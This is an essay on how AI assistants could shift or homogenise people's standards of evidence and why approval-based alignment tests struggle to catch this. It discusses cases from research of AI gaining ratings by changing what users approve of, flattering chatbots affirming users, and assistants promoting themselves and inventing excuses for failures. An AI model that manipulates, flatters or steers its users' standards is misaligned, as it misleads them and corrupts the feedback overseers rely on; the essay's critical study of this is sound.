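*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes two opposite dangers. An assistant that tailors everything to its user might trap her in an "epistemic silo", where she never meets unfamiliar views. But if most people rely on systems with overlapping training data and similar objectives, those systems could create "monocultures" that favour certain ways of gathering information, framing problems and evaluating evidence.

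Both could happen at once. A million people could have assistants that hold very different opinions but all run on one model that treats personal stories as worthless evidence. These people could argue about everything and still weigh evidence the same way. Even Gooen's factions share the standard of believing one's own assistant. The number of opinions in a society is therefore a poor measure of how many standards it has, as is the range of topics in Qiu and colleagues' chat logs.

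In *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), the American philosopher Charles Peirce explained why outsiders matter. He described a "method of authority", in which an institution teaches approved doctrines, silences rivals and keeps people ignorant of any reason to think otherwise. He thought this had kept whole societies in agreement for immense periods, with their creeds changing too slowly for anyone to notice in one lifetime. Doubt starts with a few people who see that other countries and other ages have believed very different things, and who realise that they hold their own beliefs only because of where they happened to grow up.

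Peirce's doubters are unsettled by learning how they themselves came to believe the doctrine. Kappel might object that Ann has no reason to doubt her geology just because Beth trusts the Bible, but Peirce's doubters don't need to treat foreigners as good judges of the doctrine.

If every country shared the same standards, these doubters could compare them only with those of the past. Old books would still record how people used to reason, but most people would probably ask an AI assistant what the books said. Those who did read them might see only the mistakes of people who knew no better.

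A change is also harder to notice when everyone goes through it together. Suppose people in two countries give an expert's word 30% of the weight in their judgements and the rest to what they can check for themselves. If one country drifts to 60% over fifty years, visitors from the other will find its people strangely deferential. If both drift to 60% together, visitors will notice nothing, and a survey comparing the countries will show no difference in any year. Someone could still discover the change by comparing people with their grandparents, but only if there were records of how the grandparents actually judged cases.

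Wide agreement is not bad in itself. It does no harm, for example, that people everywhere accept arithmetic. A single population is also easier to change in one respect, because a dissenter's argument has no filter to get past. The scenario depends most on the assumption that AI systems all push people's standards in the same direction until nobody keeps the old ones. Competition between companies makes this less likely, as does teenagers' wish to think differently from their parents.

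### What keeps a community open?

Societies' beliefs have rarely kept getting worse indefinitely. Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* gives several reasons. People can check some claims against the world, hear what other communities say, and adapt to new kinds of deception. Sustaining a distortion also takes many willing helpers. AI could weaken all of these constraints, according to the essay, though it could also make evidence much easier to check.

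Practical failure quickly corrects beliefs that guide what people do. A driver who is wrong about which side of the road to use soon finds out, but someone can be wrong about the age of the Earth all his life without it causing him any trouble. AI should make practical failures rarer by giving people good advice. That is mostly a benefit, but it also removes a warning that their beliefs may be mistaken. In Gooen's story, many short-term decisions become close to optimal, even for people whose view of the world is badly wrong.

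*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a related result from an economic model. If AI recommendations are accurate enough, and people readily reduce their own efforts in response, a society's shared general knowledge can eventually vanish even though everyone still receives excellent personal advice. People would not be able to detect the loss from the quality of that advice. In the model, better ways of pooling the knowledge people produce make such a collapse less likely.

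Dissent inside the community is more exposed. Peirce thought that no institution could regulate opinion on every subject, so it had to concentrate on the most important ones, and some people would reason from the rest to forbidden conclusions. But an AI system that read every message and answered every question could cover all subjects, without relying on thousands of censors who might change sides. AI could also encourage dissent. A girl in a strict community could ask an assistant questions she would not dare ask her teacher, and Marchal and colleagues suggest that an AI could play devil's advocate in a group that agrees too easily. Much depends on who controls the assistant, because if the elders can read her conversations, she would be safer looking for answers in library books.

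Trade and law sometimes change communities that argument does not. Polygamy was a defining practice of the Mormon Church until the federal government put the Church under intense pressure. In 1890 its president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a revelation that Mormons should give up polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it, according to Forethought's essay on convergence. Such pressure can just as easily push a community towards worse views, but it works only on people who need something from their neighbours, and AI could remove that need. The factions Gooen describes trade through their agents, so their members could do business for years without meeting. Shlegeris expects AI to deal with any outside institutions that an enclave can't avoid.

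Family ties could suffer too. Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, discusses a study in *Science* that found that chatbots, as of mid-2025, affirmed what their users had done 49% more often than people did. Participants who discussed a real conflict in their lives with a flattering chatbot came away surer that they were right and less willing to make peace. A man who has fallen out with his sister over his new beliefs might therefore never ring her. But the harm, as Tappin notes, depends on what would have happened otherwise, and the man's friends might have taken his side too.

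Shared prediction gives people with different standards something they can check together, as the physicist and the oracle's followers could with the wells. AI can make forecasts cheap, which should strengthen this check on near-term questions. But a crowd forecasts well largely because its members make different mistakes, and Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, points out that this independence may collapse when people consult language models. Suppose *n* people are each typically wrong by σ, with no shared bias to begin with, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The typical error of their average is then

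σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

If 100 people are typically off by 10 points, their average will be off by about 1 point when their errors are unrelated and by about 7 when the errors have a correlation of 0.5. The people with correlated errors would also agree more closely, and so might feel more confident. This is mainly a danger for a single population, because rival communities with different systems could still catch each other's mistakes if they kept comparing forecasts.

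Members who leave can tell their old friends what life is like elsewhere. One reader of Shlegeris's post expected AI to help them, since nobody would sell a chatbot that stops its user from ever talking to an honest one. The reader thought most people would eventually try an honest chatbot out of curiosity or come across one by chance, and it would patiently keep the conversation going. Shlegeris replied that he saw no structural difference between talking to an honest chatbot and talking to a dishonest one trying to take all your possessions, so people could reasonably want a trusted AI to monitor any such conversation. The trusted AI might be able to tell the two apart, but a parent choosing one for a child may want it to block both.

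The wealth that Shlegeris assumes would make a sealed community easier to leave, because a nineteen-year-old who walked out could live on the same public income as everyone else. If there were many such communities, she could join another one or live among people who belonged to none. But if there were only one set of standards, everyone she met would count the same things as reasons, even if she changed her town, her friends and her assistant.

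## Can people's approval test an AI that has shaped their standards?

People may be content with an AI that helped to form their standards. Under many proposals for aligning AI, this would count in the AI's favour, because the proposals rely on an endorsement test, which judges an AI's conduct by whether the people affected approve of it. The simple form of the test is based on whether they approve now, and the reflective form on whether they would approve if they were better informed or had thought about it for longer.

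People's approval is an attractive test because developers can't write down everything people value, and many would rather not decide for everyone else what is good. *Who's in Charge?* holds that people have to discover their values for themselves, so even a well-meaning assistant may disempower its users if it replaces their value judgements with its own. Approval is also easy to collect. Developers commonly ask people to compare answers, train a "preference model" to predict which answer people will prefer, and train the assistant to give answers the model rates highly.

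### What a thumbs-up leaves out

*Who's in Charge?* also gives evidence against the simple test. Its researchers looked for conversations with the chatbot Claude that might distort people's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations sampled. But among conversations that users rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of these distortions got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

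The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. Approval fell when people had acted on the AI's judgement or adopted its values in a way they later regretted, which is not surprising, since regret was part of how the study identified such cases. But approval stayed high when people had come to believe something false. This is more worrying for the endorsement test, because people can't rate an assistant lower for misleading them until they find out that it has. The study did not measure standards of evidence, but people whose standards had changed might be even less likely to object, since the facts that should alert them might no longer seem relevant.

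Training an AI to win people's approval can also reward it for changing what they approve of. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, whose AI can show him conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes them and rates the first one −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates every later one +100. If the AI's aim is to maximise the sum of the ratings Bob gives at the time, converting him gives a positive total by the third showing (−100 + 100 + 100 = 100). If only Bob's final opinion counts, one showing is enough. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles the second case, because people judge an answer after reading it.

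These invented numbers show only that such an incentive can exist. The model represents Bob's change as a change in how he rates things, which can come from anything that affects his ratings, including his beliefs. Someone who becomes a conspiracy theorist has quite possibly changed his standards too, and may now look for culprits as Connie does.

### Better informed by whose standards?

The reflective test seems to handle Bob's case, since he might object if he understood what had happened to him. A well-known version is "coherent extrapolated volition", which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. It is based on what people would want if, among other things, they were more like the people they wished they were.

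But someone has to decide what would make Bob better informed. Bob used to think being well informed meant reading good newspapers, and he now thinks it means reading the forums that the newspapers ignore. Henry, the creationist, would not consider anyone well informed about the age of the Earth unless they had studied Genesis.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) examines the view that people should value whatever an idealised version of them would value. He considers three ways to choose the idealisation. One is to choose it without consulting the person's own attitudes, for example by giving them all the information there is. But a mind that could hold so much would hardly be human. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who urges him to fill the world with intricate flowing machines rather than happy puppies and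 can't explain why in terms he would understand. Such minds might also have different values depending on the order in which they had learned things.

Another way is to let people choose how they would like to reflect. But they may be torn about that, or choose badly, and some would choose a method that ended inquiry early. The remaining option is to use the method they would choose if they were already idealised. This is circular, like using the best voting procedure to decide which voting procedure is best. People idealised by a method might still endorse it, but Carlsmith thinks such endorsement is too easy to get, since a brainwashed person could describe the brainwashing as seeing the light.

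He hopes, but doesn't assume, that many methods of reflection would lead to similar values, which would make the choice of method matter less. The view he is examining also holds that there is no independent truth about values for an idealised person to get wrong. Standards of evidence are different, because a pesticide either kills bees or doesn't, whatever anyone would think on reflection. But people who want to know which way of becoming informed is more accurate face epistemic circularity again.

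The reflective test is also hard to carry out. Kanwal and Tran point out that people often form a preference while answering a question about it. For example, they like a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the figures are equivalent. Whoever informs people before asking for their approval therefore influences the answer. If an AI informs them, a second AI could check it, but Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* warns of a regress in which subtle errors in the first system might grow as later systems build on its judgements.

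### A town that changes its mind about evidence

Suppose a farming town gives every proposal two scores from 0 to 1. The first, *c*, is how well the proposal does in independent checks such as field trials. The second, *e*, is how strongly the town's AI assistant endorses it. The town accepts any proposal for which 0.8*c* + 0.2*e* is at least 0.5.

The assistant strongly recommends a new pesticide (*e* = 0.9), but it does badly in the trials (*c* = 0.2). Its total is

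0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.34,

so the town turns it down. Over the next ten years, the assistant gives a lot of good advice about small things, people get out of the habit of running trials, and the weights drift to 0.3 and 0.7. Someone proposes the pesticide again. The trial results and the assistant's opinion are the same as before, but the total is now

0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.69,

and the town accepts it.

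A farmer then asks whether the drift was acceptable. The independent checks suggest that it was not (*c* = 0.1), because harvests have been worse since the town stopped relying on trials. The assistant rates it as acceptable (*e* = 0.9). The drift scores 0.26 under the old weights and 0.66 under the new ones. The townspeople would approve of whichever standards they held at the time, so a vote before the drift would find that the town had gone wrong, and a vote after it would find that the town had learned to take good advice.

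If the assistant's weight rises by 0.05 a year, the pesticide first passes in the fifth year, with a score of 0.515. The drift still fails that year, with a score of 0.46, but passes in the sixth, when it reaches 0.5. So for about a year, the townspeople would accept the pesticide but disapprove of what was happening to their standards. The reflective test would not help them much after that, because becoming better informed would mean running more trials under the old standards but talking to the assistant for longer under the new ones.

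The assistant could endorse people's reliance on it without scheming. Forethought describes how a mediocre tool might win people's trust before better ones exist, then keep that trust because commercial incentives lead it to promote itself and disparage its rivals.

The example doesn't show that the drift was bad, though. If the trials were sloppy, the poor harvests were due to the weather, and the assistant was nearly always right, the new weights would be an improvement, but every number above would be the same. Carroll and colleagues similarly point out that if we keep the mathematics of Bob's example but change the story, the AI's influence can seem desirable.

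A change in values alone would be easier to criticise. Suppose the town keeps its original weights, but years of talking to the assistant have left people caring more about this year's harvest and less about bees. If field trials show that crops fail without bees to pollinate them, the townspeople will take the result seriously. If they discover that the assistant had wrongly told them the bees were thriving, they can see that they came to care less because of a mistake. Their standards of evidence can't tell them how much a bee matters for its own sake, and some changes in values don't rest on any factual claim, but they can still discover that someone misled them. Once the weights have drifted, the same trials count for much less, and the assistant can outweigh them by standing by what it said.

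Marchal and colleagues want developers to calibrate AI systems to human epistemic norms, partly to prevent what they call "epistemic drift". Developers who calibrated this town's assistant to the town's current norms would find little to correct, because the assistant has helped shape those norms. They would therefore have to decide which year's norms to use before they began.

### Judging by the old standards

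They could use the norms from before the town had an assistant. On the old weights the drift scores 0.26, so the assistant fails.

But this protects bad standards as well as good ones. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the AI arrived, a system that served his initial preferences would keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he lost interest, it would try to revive it. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in", and note that asking Bob again from time to time might not help, because he would probably ask for more.

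Suppose a second town starts with weights of 0.3 for the checks and 0.7 for its assistant, and then learns to run proper trials. The trials strongly support relying on trials (*c* = 0.9), but the assistant advises against it (*e* = 0.1). The change scores 0.34 by the town's old weights and fails, though it would score 0.74 by the weights of 0.8 and 0.2 that the town is moving towards. Judging changes by the old weights would have saved the first town, but it stops this one from learning.

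Someone could reply that standards can allow for their own revision. Bellarmine's rule, for example, required him to reinterpret the Bible if anyone demonstrated that the Earth moved. On this reading, a change is acceptable if people could have justified it by their old standards. That allows much ordinary learning, but not the kind that people can appreciate only afterwards. A three-year-old, for instance, has no standard by which to approve of learning statistics.

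Serving people's earlier wishes can also make them miserable. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a character named Derek has a great ambition to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served his earlier wishes would push him into poetry and keep him there.

### Judging by the standards people would have had

We could leave room for learning by asking what standards people would have come to hold without the AI. Carroll and colleagues call this the "natural" evolution of a person's preferences, meaning how they would have changed if the system had always done nothing. People in the first town might have come to trust its trials a little less over ten years anyway, and only the rest of the change would count against the assistant.

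But "doing nothing" is hard to define here. The town might have had no AI while its neighbours all used one, or had a rival company's assistant, or existed in a world where nobody had invented AI assistants. Each would probably have led to different standards. Carroll and colleagues admit the difficulty and advise particular caution about influence where inaction is especially hard to define. Researchers could estimate what one town's standards would have been without an assistant by comparing it with similar towns that had none. If every town had used one for thirty years, researchers would have no such towns for comparison, and the younger adults would have no earlier standards of their own to go back to.

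The standards people would have had without AI may also be poor. Suppose the town would have come to follow a radio host who taught his listeners to laugh at statistics. An assistant that taught people to read a trial properly would then be judged by the standards of the host's listeners. Carroll and colleagues make the general objection that using the natural course of events as the measure gives up on AI helping people do better than they would have done by themselves.

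### Asking for approval before and after

A more cautious rule would accept an AI's influence only if people approve of it both before and after it changes them. Carroll and colleagues propose a strict version. They call a policy "unambiguously desirable" if every version of a person that could come about would do at least as well with it, by that version's own lights, as with the AI doing nothing. In symbols,

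EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every θ,

where π is the AI's policy, π₀ is the policy of doing nothing, θ is a state of mind the person could come to have, and EU_θ is how good the expected outcome is as judged from that state. If several policies qualify, the AI should follow one that can't be improved for some versions without making it worse for others.

In the first town, a proposal would have to score at least 0.5 under both sets of weights. A flood wall that scored 0.6 on both the checks and the endorsement would pass, since its total is 0.6 under either set of weights. Neither the pesticide nor the drift would pass.

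This rule favours the status quo. Both versions of Bob accept only a policy in which the AI does nothing. The second town would never learn to run trials, because it would reject the idea under its old weights. Under the strict version, if an AI could turn a mild man into a fanatic, the fanatic would have a veto even if the AI never changed the man. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is very conservative, and suggest that if it permits nothing, developers should consider whether to build the system. But if the AI does nothing, the second town will go on making bad decisions. An assistant could also talk people into approving of a change before it happens, so asking them beforehand doesn't guarantee an answer free of its influence.

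They compared eight rules for deciding which of a person's preferences an AI should serve, including these three, and found that each either encouraged influence people might not want or was too cautious to be practical. Their small, simple examples show that each rule can fail, but not how often it would. They also assumed that the AI knew exactly how people's preferences would change. Real systems won't know this, which makes the result more discouraging.

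### Looking at how the change came about

One could instead ask how people's standards changed, without using either the old or the new standards to judge the result. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop paper, argues that people's values can change in legitimate and illegitimate ways, and that AI should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. This approach would allow the second town to learn. It would also let someone object to how standards changed without first proving that the new ones were worse, as with the town whose schools the conquerors took over.

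It is hard to say which kinds of influence are legitimate. Perhaps people should be able to steer the change and to stop it. Someone who signs up for a statistics course can drop out, while a cult makes leaving very hard. The first town is in between. Anyone there could have run a field trial at any time, but nobody chose the drift, because nobody noticed it.

Carlsmith considers whether a kind of persuasion is suspect if it would have worked whatever the message was. If a fiery speaker could convince you of anything, you have reason to be wary of what he has convinced you of. But people also become attached to whichever town they grew up in, and few would call that brainwashing. And some troubling influences do depend on their content. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who hears about the novel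 may regard it as a kind of brainwashing, but if she read it, she would see it as a revelation.

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith argues that people don't yet understand manipulation well enough to say where it begins, beyond obvious cases such as brainwashing. He thinks advanced AI systems will constantly face unfamiliar cases because they will be so good at predicting how people respond. They often won't be able to ask people for a ruling, because the case may be too complicated, there may not be time, or the AI may foresee that people's answer would depend on how it phrased the question.

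Carlsmith applies the same reflective test here: he wants AI systems to extend people's concepts to such cases in ways that people would endorse on reflection. He accepts that different people might still endorse different things. In his view, an AI's idea of honesty or manipulation only needs to be good enough for the cases that matter, and he thinks AI systems that are unsure about a philosophical question can often just ask.

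Examining the process should catch crude interference. If someone had secretly falsified the field trials, the townspeople could object by their old standards or their new ones. But if the weights drifted because the assistant gave people thousands of accurate and useful answers, it is much less clear what they could object to. They would need a standard for how far a good record on small questions justifies trusting a source on large ones, and that is one of the standards that changed.

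### When being convinced means less

*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* also casts doubt on changing someone's mind by giving them a good argument, which most people would probably call the most legitimate way to do it. It argues that AI will become far more persuasive than people within our lifetimes and may well not be reliably truthful. If so, finding an argument convincing would no longer be much of a sign that its conclusion is true. This would weaken the support for the conclusion without being evidence against it, as in Ranalli's case of the wall under red lights. Philosophers call this undercutting defeat.

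Suppose someone who hears the case for a claim is convinced 80% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false. If she starts at even odds and is convinced, she should be 80% confident. Now suppose an AI makes the case and convinces her 95% of the time if the claim is true and 90% of the time if it is false. She will feel convinced more often, but when she does, she should be only about 51% confident (0.95 ÷ 1.85).

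McKenna, in *Sophistry on Steroids?*, thinks that some of the worries about AI persuasion are overblown, citing research in which AI was roughly as persuasive as people in many contexts. In four more recent experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, reported in the newsletter article *Believe Me*, AI systems were better than people at persuasion by text. But being better than people is still some way from being able to convince almost anyone of almost anything.

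The argument also depends on whether AI is equally persuasive about true and false claims, which matters more than how persuasive it is overall. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues restricted GPT-4o to accurate arguments, for example, it was much better at weakening belief in a conspiracy theory than at strengthening it. If an AI argued for equal numbers of true and false claims, and convinced people of 95% of the true ones but only 10% of the false ones, someone it had convinced should be about 90% confident that the claim was true. Truthful AI could therefore be very persuasive without giving people a reason to distrust argument.

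People also don't have to rely on a feeling of conviction when they can check an argument themselves. A mathematician can verify a proof line by line, whoever wrote it. The problem is worse for the arguments a reflective test would need, which are long arguments about politics, morality or what should count as evidence. People have little way to judge these except by how convincing they seem. If the townspeople approved of the new weights after hearing the assistant's case for them, their approval would be little evidence that the weights were good, unless they would have rejected the assistant's case for worse ones.

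People could protect themselves by refusing to be persuaded by any argument. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) expects that people who know AI can argue well for anything might become more stubborn and more sceptical of arguments. They would then ignore good arguments, including those that should change their plans. In the second town, people who had stopped listening to arguments would also reject the case for running trials.

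McKenna worries mainly that a few powerful actors might come to dominate the "marketplace of arguments", the stock of arguments people use to discuss moral and political questions. That could happen even if AI were no more persuasive than a good human speaker. Suppose the first town holds a public debate about its drift, and nearly everyone on both sides has prepared by asking the same assistant for the best points. The farmer who mentions the poor harvests may then find that his opponents all have the same well-prepared answer, and that his own side has never heard of the trials.

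## What could outsiders still appeal to?

The farmer who mentions the poor harvests might look for outside help, perhaps from an agronomist in a county where people still rely on field trials. The townspeople listen to her politely, but they give trials little weight, and their assistant has an answer to everything she reports. To change their minds by reasoning, she has to find something relevant to the dispute that they already accept.

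### What nobody disputes

If Pritchard is right that people who understand each other share many hinges, the agronomist and the townspeople at least trust their eyes, their memories and their arithmetic. An outsider can use these shared certainties to correct a community whose own method depends on them. The village that settles questions about the past by scripture probably works out the age of the world by adding up the ages in its genealogies. If the geologist spots a mistake in the addition, the villagers will change the total. If she finds an older copy of the text, in which several patriarchs are a hundred years older when their sons are born, the villagers will have to decide which copy to believe, and her opinion of the parchment might count.

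She could add a thousand years to the age of the world in this way, but not four billion. The villagers use their eyes and arithmetic to apply their rule about scripture, so correcting a mistake in either only helps them apply the rule better.

The farming town should be easier to persuade, because its people still give trials some weight. With weights of 0.3 for the trials and 0.7 for the assistant, a proposal that the assistant rates at 0.9 passes the 0.5 threshold even if it scores nothing in the trials (0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63). But if the assistant's rating is between about 0.29 and 0.71, the trials can decide whether the proposal passes. The agronomist would do better to start with proposals like these than with the pesticide. If trials served the town well there, people might come to rely on them more elsewhere, for reasons they already recognised. The geologist can't take this approach to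 the age of the world, because the villagers give her cliff no weight.

### Wells and excuses

People who disagree about evidence usually still care about outcomes, such as whether a well yields water. In the example of the wells, the physicist was right 36 times in 40 and the oracle 22 times. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree about 46% of wells, and the physicist will be right in about 88% of those disagreements. Over 22 wells, they would disagree about ten times, and she would be right in about nine of those cases. A village that accepted outcomes as a test could therefore learn whom to ask in a single digging season.

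The oracle's followers can dismiss all this by blaming each dry well on an impure digger. An outsider may never talk them out of believing in impurity, but she could ask them to say who is impure before anyone digs. They will find it awkward to refuse if they think impurity is a real condition they can recognise. If the oracle then does just as badly with diggers everyone accepted as pure, it has failed by the followers' own rule. They could still answer that only a dry well reveals impurity, but then no well could count against the oracle.

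An AI assistant could make the excuses much more convincing by inventing a plausible new one for each dry well before anyone had tested the last. If asked, it could also keep a list of the excuses and the results of testing each one.

None of this settles questions whose answers nobody can check, such as what the valley was like ten thousand years ago. In Gooen's story, the losing systems retreat to questions like these.

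### Traditions in crisis

Sometimes a community can no longer excuse its failures in a way that satisfies its own members. MacIntyre (2012), in the 1977 essay *Epistemological crises, dramatic narrative, and the philosophy of science*, introduces such crises with examples from ordinary life. A man believes that his employers and colleagues value him highly, but they fire him. Another believes that the members of a club are his close friends, but they vote against admitting him. Neither can trust the way he used to interpret other people's behavior.

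According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre*, such a person needs both a new interpretation and a story that explains how he could sensibly have held his old beliefs and how they misled him so badly. MacIntyre takes a similar idea from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, who thought that a new theory should explain why the one it replaces seemed promising and why it failed. This was partly an answer to Thomas Kuhn, who had compared scientific revolutions to religious conversions. MacIntyre objected that Kuhn put everything in question at once. He made the same complaint about Descartes, whose universal doubt he considered an invitation to mental breakdown. He would presumably have worried about Nguyen's advice to suspend all one's beliefs and collect them afresh.

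Suppose the oracle has always sent diggers to places where a certain reed grows. The reed marks shallow water, so the wells there were good for generations, but the water table has since dropped. The physicist can explain why the followers' great-grandparents were sensible to trust the oracle and why the wells dug today are dry. The priests can only say that people are less pure than they used to be. A follower who wants to make sense of her village's history has a reason to prefer the physicist's account, even if she doesn't already accept physics as the higher authority.

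*MacIntyre, narrative rationality and faith* (2001) argues that people who change traditions in this way are moving towards greater intelligibility, not choosing irrationally. But a religious tradition might overcome a crisis with its own resources, and its claims would then be justified. This makes the test fairer than most, because an outsider who proposes it has to accept that the insiders might pass.

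Critics doubt that MacIntyre is entitled to the test. He holds that standards of rationality belong to traditions and have histories, so there are "rationalities rather than rationality". The critics object that his theory either contradicts this or depends on the standards of his own tradition, and so doesn't escape relativism. *In defense of the rationality of traditions* (2015) argues that the objection is mistaken. Even if it is mistaken, the test works only if the followers care about explaining their past errors. Most communities probably do, because most have some story about how their ancestors went wrong. But the priests' story about purity is also such a story.

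The greater difficulty is that a crisis has to happen. MacIntyre's examples begin with a shock, but the farming town changed its weights by 0.05 a year and never had one. The grandchildren who blame the diggers have dry wells but no crisis either. If an assistant explains away each failure as it comes, the failures may never add up to anything that troubles people. And nobody can borrow an explanation from another tradition if no other tradition is left. Outsiders can be there when a crisis comes, with an explanation that doesn't treat people as fools for having believed what they did.

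### Choosing methods without knowing who you will be

The parties to a deep disagreement can't give each other evidence that one method is more reliable, so Michael Lynch looks for a practical reason to share methods. In *Epistemic circularity and epistemic disagreement* (2010), he proposes a "method game" modelled on the political philosopher John Rawls's question of what principles of justice people would choose if they did not know their own place in society.

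*Choosing epistemic methods a Rawlsian game* (2013), a summary of Lynch's chapter, describes a game in which players decide which methods of finding things out an imaginary world should privilege. Schools would teach the privileged methods, researchers would be judged by them, and they would override other methods in a conflict. The players must suppose that they will live in this world, but they may not assume that any method is more reliable there than another, or favour methods because of their own upbringing or religion. Lynch thinks self-interest would lead them to choose methods that are repeatable, adaptable to new problems, public (people can judge the results openly) and widespread (people can use them without belonging to a select few).

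A player who doesn't know whether she will be the priest or the digger has a good reason not to privilege revelations that only the priest can hear. This reason is practical and would hold even if the revelations were true. Lynch lets the players choose using whatever methods they already have, because the rules forbid only certain assumptions. He also gives a moral reason for playing, which is that people who respect each other as judges owe each other reasons even for their most basic methods.

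An AI assistant would do rather well in this game. Anyone can ask it again, it takes on almost any problem, and many people have one. So the outcome would depend largely on whether its answers are public, meaning that people other than the user can judge them. A field trial is public because a sceptical neighbour can walk over and count the plants. An assistant's answer is public if it leads the neighbour to evidence he can check himself. If he can check the answer only by asking the same assistant, it is no more public than the priest's revelation, even if many people receive the same answer.

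Henry may not want to play. He would have to choose methods for a world without assuming that scripture is reliable there, and he might object that this means imagining a world without God and asking what God's followers should do in it. Someone who thinks her soul is at stake won't find convenience a strong reason. People whose standards an AI has shaped could play sincerely and still end up with the same standards, because they might ask the assistant which methods count as public.

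Lagewaard (2021), in *Agnostic Response to Deep Disagreement*, objects that the game is neither realistic nor desirable. On this view, it has no bearing on the actual world, which is diverse and where some groups already suffer injustice as knowers, and it restricts the reasons they may give. For example, a woman might describe how a clinic treated her. Nobody can repeat her experience, and people like her may be few, so officials could use a rule that favours repeatable and widespread methods as an excuse to ignore her. Lynch could reply that openly collecting many such reports is a public method. That seems right, but someone would have to take the first few reports seriously enough to collect more.

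Klemens Kappel raises a different doubt in *The Problem of Deep Disagreement*. He accepts that the problem is practical but thinks it concerns the shared factual beliefs that people need to make decisions together. He finds none of the solutions he discusses satisfactory, including Lynch's. In the farming town, people could agree on methods without agreeing on the facts. They might agree, for Lynch's reasons, that schools should teach field trials. But when the council met to vote on the pesticide, half of them might still believe that it was harmless to bees because the assistant said so.

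### A theory of good reasoning that everyone accepts

Much of this would be easier if people could agree on what makes reasoning correct. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography and his long involvement in AI safety, raised this hope in a comment on Shlegeris's 2025 post about sealed communities. Dai suggested "metaphilosophical paternalism", in which AI systems guided by a true theory of metaphilosophy would support people's philosophical reasoning and correct their errors. This would help people resist ideas that spread by exploiting their weaknesses and avoid their own mistakes.

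No theory of metaphilosophy exists yet, so Wei Dai wants to pause AI, presumably for several decades, until someone finds one. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he argues more generally that several of the risks AI would pose even if it never seized power may be insoluble without a pause that long. He hopes that most people could eventually agree on a theory of metaphilosophy without anyone having to impose it, much as there is little controversy today about what counts as correct mathematical or scientific reasoning. If that failed, he would have people survey whatever theories had emerged and decide together what to do.

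One reply was that a fair number of people will judge any such theory by whether it lets them keep particular beliefs. Henry, for instance, could look up what the theory implies about Genesis before deciding whether it was any good. The only tactics that could talk these people out of judging it that way could equally well have persuaded them of many other things.

Dai granted that this was quite plausible and said he had claimed only "some hope". A good theory might attract nearly everyone despite its effect on their beliefs. Or its consequences might take so much time and computing to work out that people would not reject it in advance. This second possibility is uncomfortable. People are right to accept arithmetic without knowing what it will show about their debts, but Henry might say that he would never have accepted the theory if he had known where it led, and that somebody did know.

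Dai added that what to do about people who reject the theory is itself a philosophical question, which the theory could help answer. It might show that it is justified to impose policies on them or to use even-handed persuasion tactics, or it might help people find better tactics. The theory could certainly help those who accept it decide how to behave, but it gives the others no new reason to go along, because the answer would come from the theory they reject.

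Someone else doubted that there is a good theory to find, especially one that offers more certainty than mathematics. Dai answered that people don't fully understand mathematical reasoning either. They still argue about whether numbers exist or mathematics is a game with symbols, and about puzzles such as Berry's paradox, in which the phrase "the smallest positive integer not definable in under eleven words" seems to define that integer in only ten words. He also thought it would be very strange if no good theory existed, because there would then be no objective or commonly agreed way to tell how good a philosophical argument was, even with unlimited time. He noted that many people say morality is subjective, but almost nobody says that claim itself is subjective. If long research found no good theory, he hoped there would at least be an explanation of why.

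The comparison with mathematics can also support a more modest hope, that people can share a practice of checking without sharing a theory of it. Mathematicians nearly always agree about whether a proof works, even though they disagree about what numbers are. But the villagers and the geologist don't share a practice for checking the question that divides them, and it's not obvious that a theory would give them one.

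In another discussion, Wei Dai wrote that people need to know the right way to reflect on topics such as values, and that the answer has to be so convincing that everyone ends up agreeing. This is a very high standard, and he asked whether anyone had other ideas. One obstacle he mentions is that people partly use moral views to compete for status and can't easily admit it, because doing so would lower their status. If so, a person might reject a sound theory that contradicted none of her beliefs, just because the wrong people had accepted it first.

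In a 2026 interview, Dai discussed the subject again with Fin Moorhouse of Forethought. They considered whether people must solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AI with crucial questions about the long-run future, and whether AI will inevitably be less competent at philosophy than at coding, mathematics and science. They also asked whether a good future requires philosophers to converge, or whether well-designed institutions would be enough. If institutions are enough, Henry and Richard need rules for living next to each other more than they need a theory they both accept.

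### What may people do when reasons run out?

Wittgenstein's missionaries kept persuading people after their reasons ran out. Commenters on Shlegeris's post call a tactic symmetrical if it would have worked as well for a falsehood. An outsider who uses such a tactic may be right about the age of the Earth, but that isn't why she succeeds. Her opponents can use it too, and then the side with more money or better AI will win. She also can't say that the tactic is permissible for people who are sure of the truth, because everyone in a deep disagreement is sure of it.

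A standard that rejected every influence other than argument would rule out too much. Matthew Stevenson's Shabbat dinners helped Derek Black leave white nationalism, though cults also recruit lonely people by inviting them to dinner. Stevenson's dinners mainly made Black willing to listen, and Black then spent years working out what to believe. That kind of influence still leaves a person to weigh the arguments, whereas an AI that knows which tone of voice will make someone believe anything makes the arguments irrelevant.

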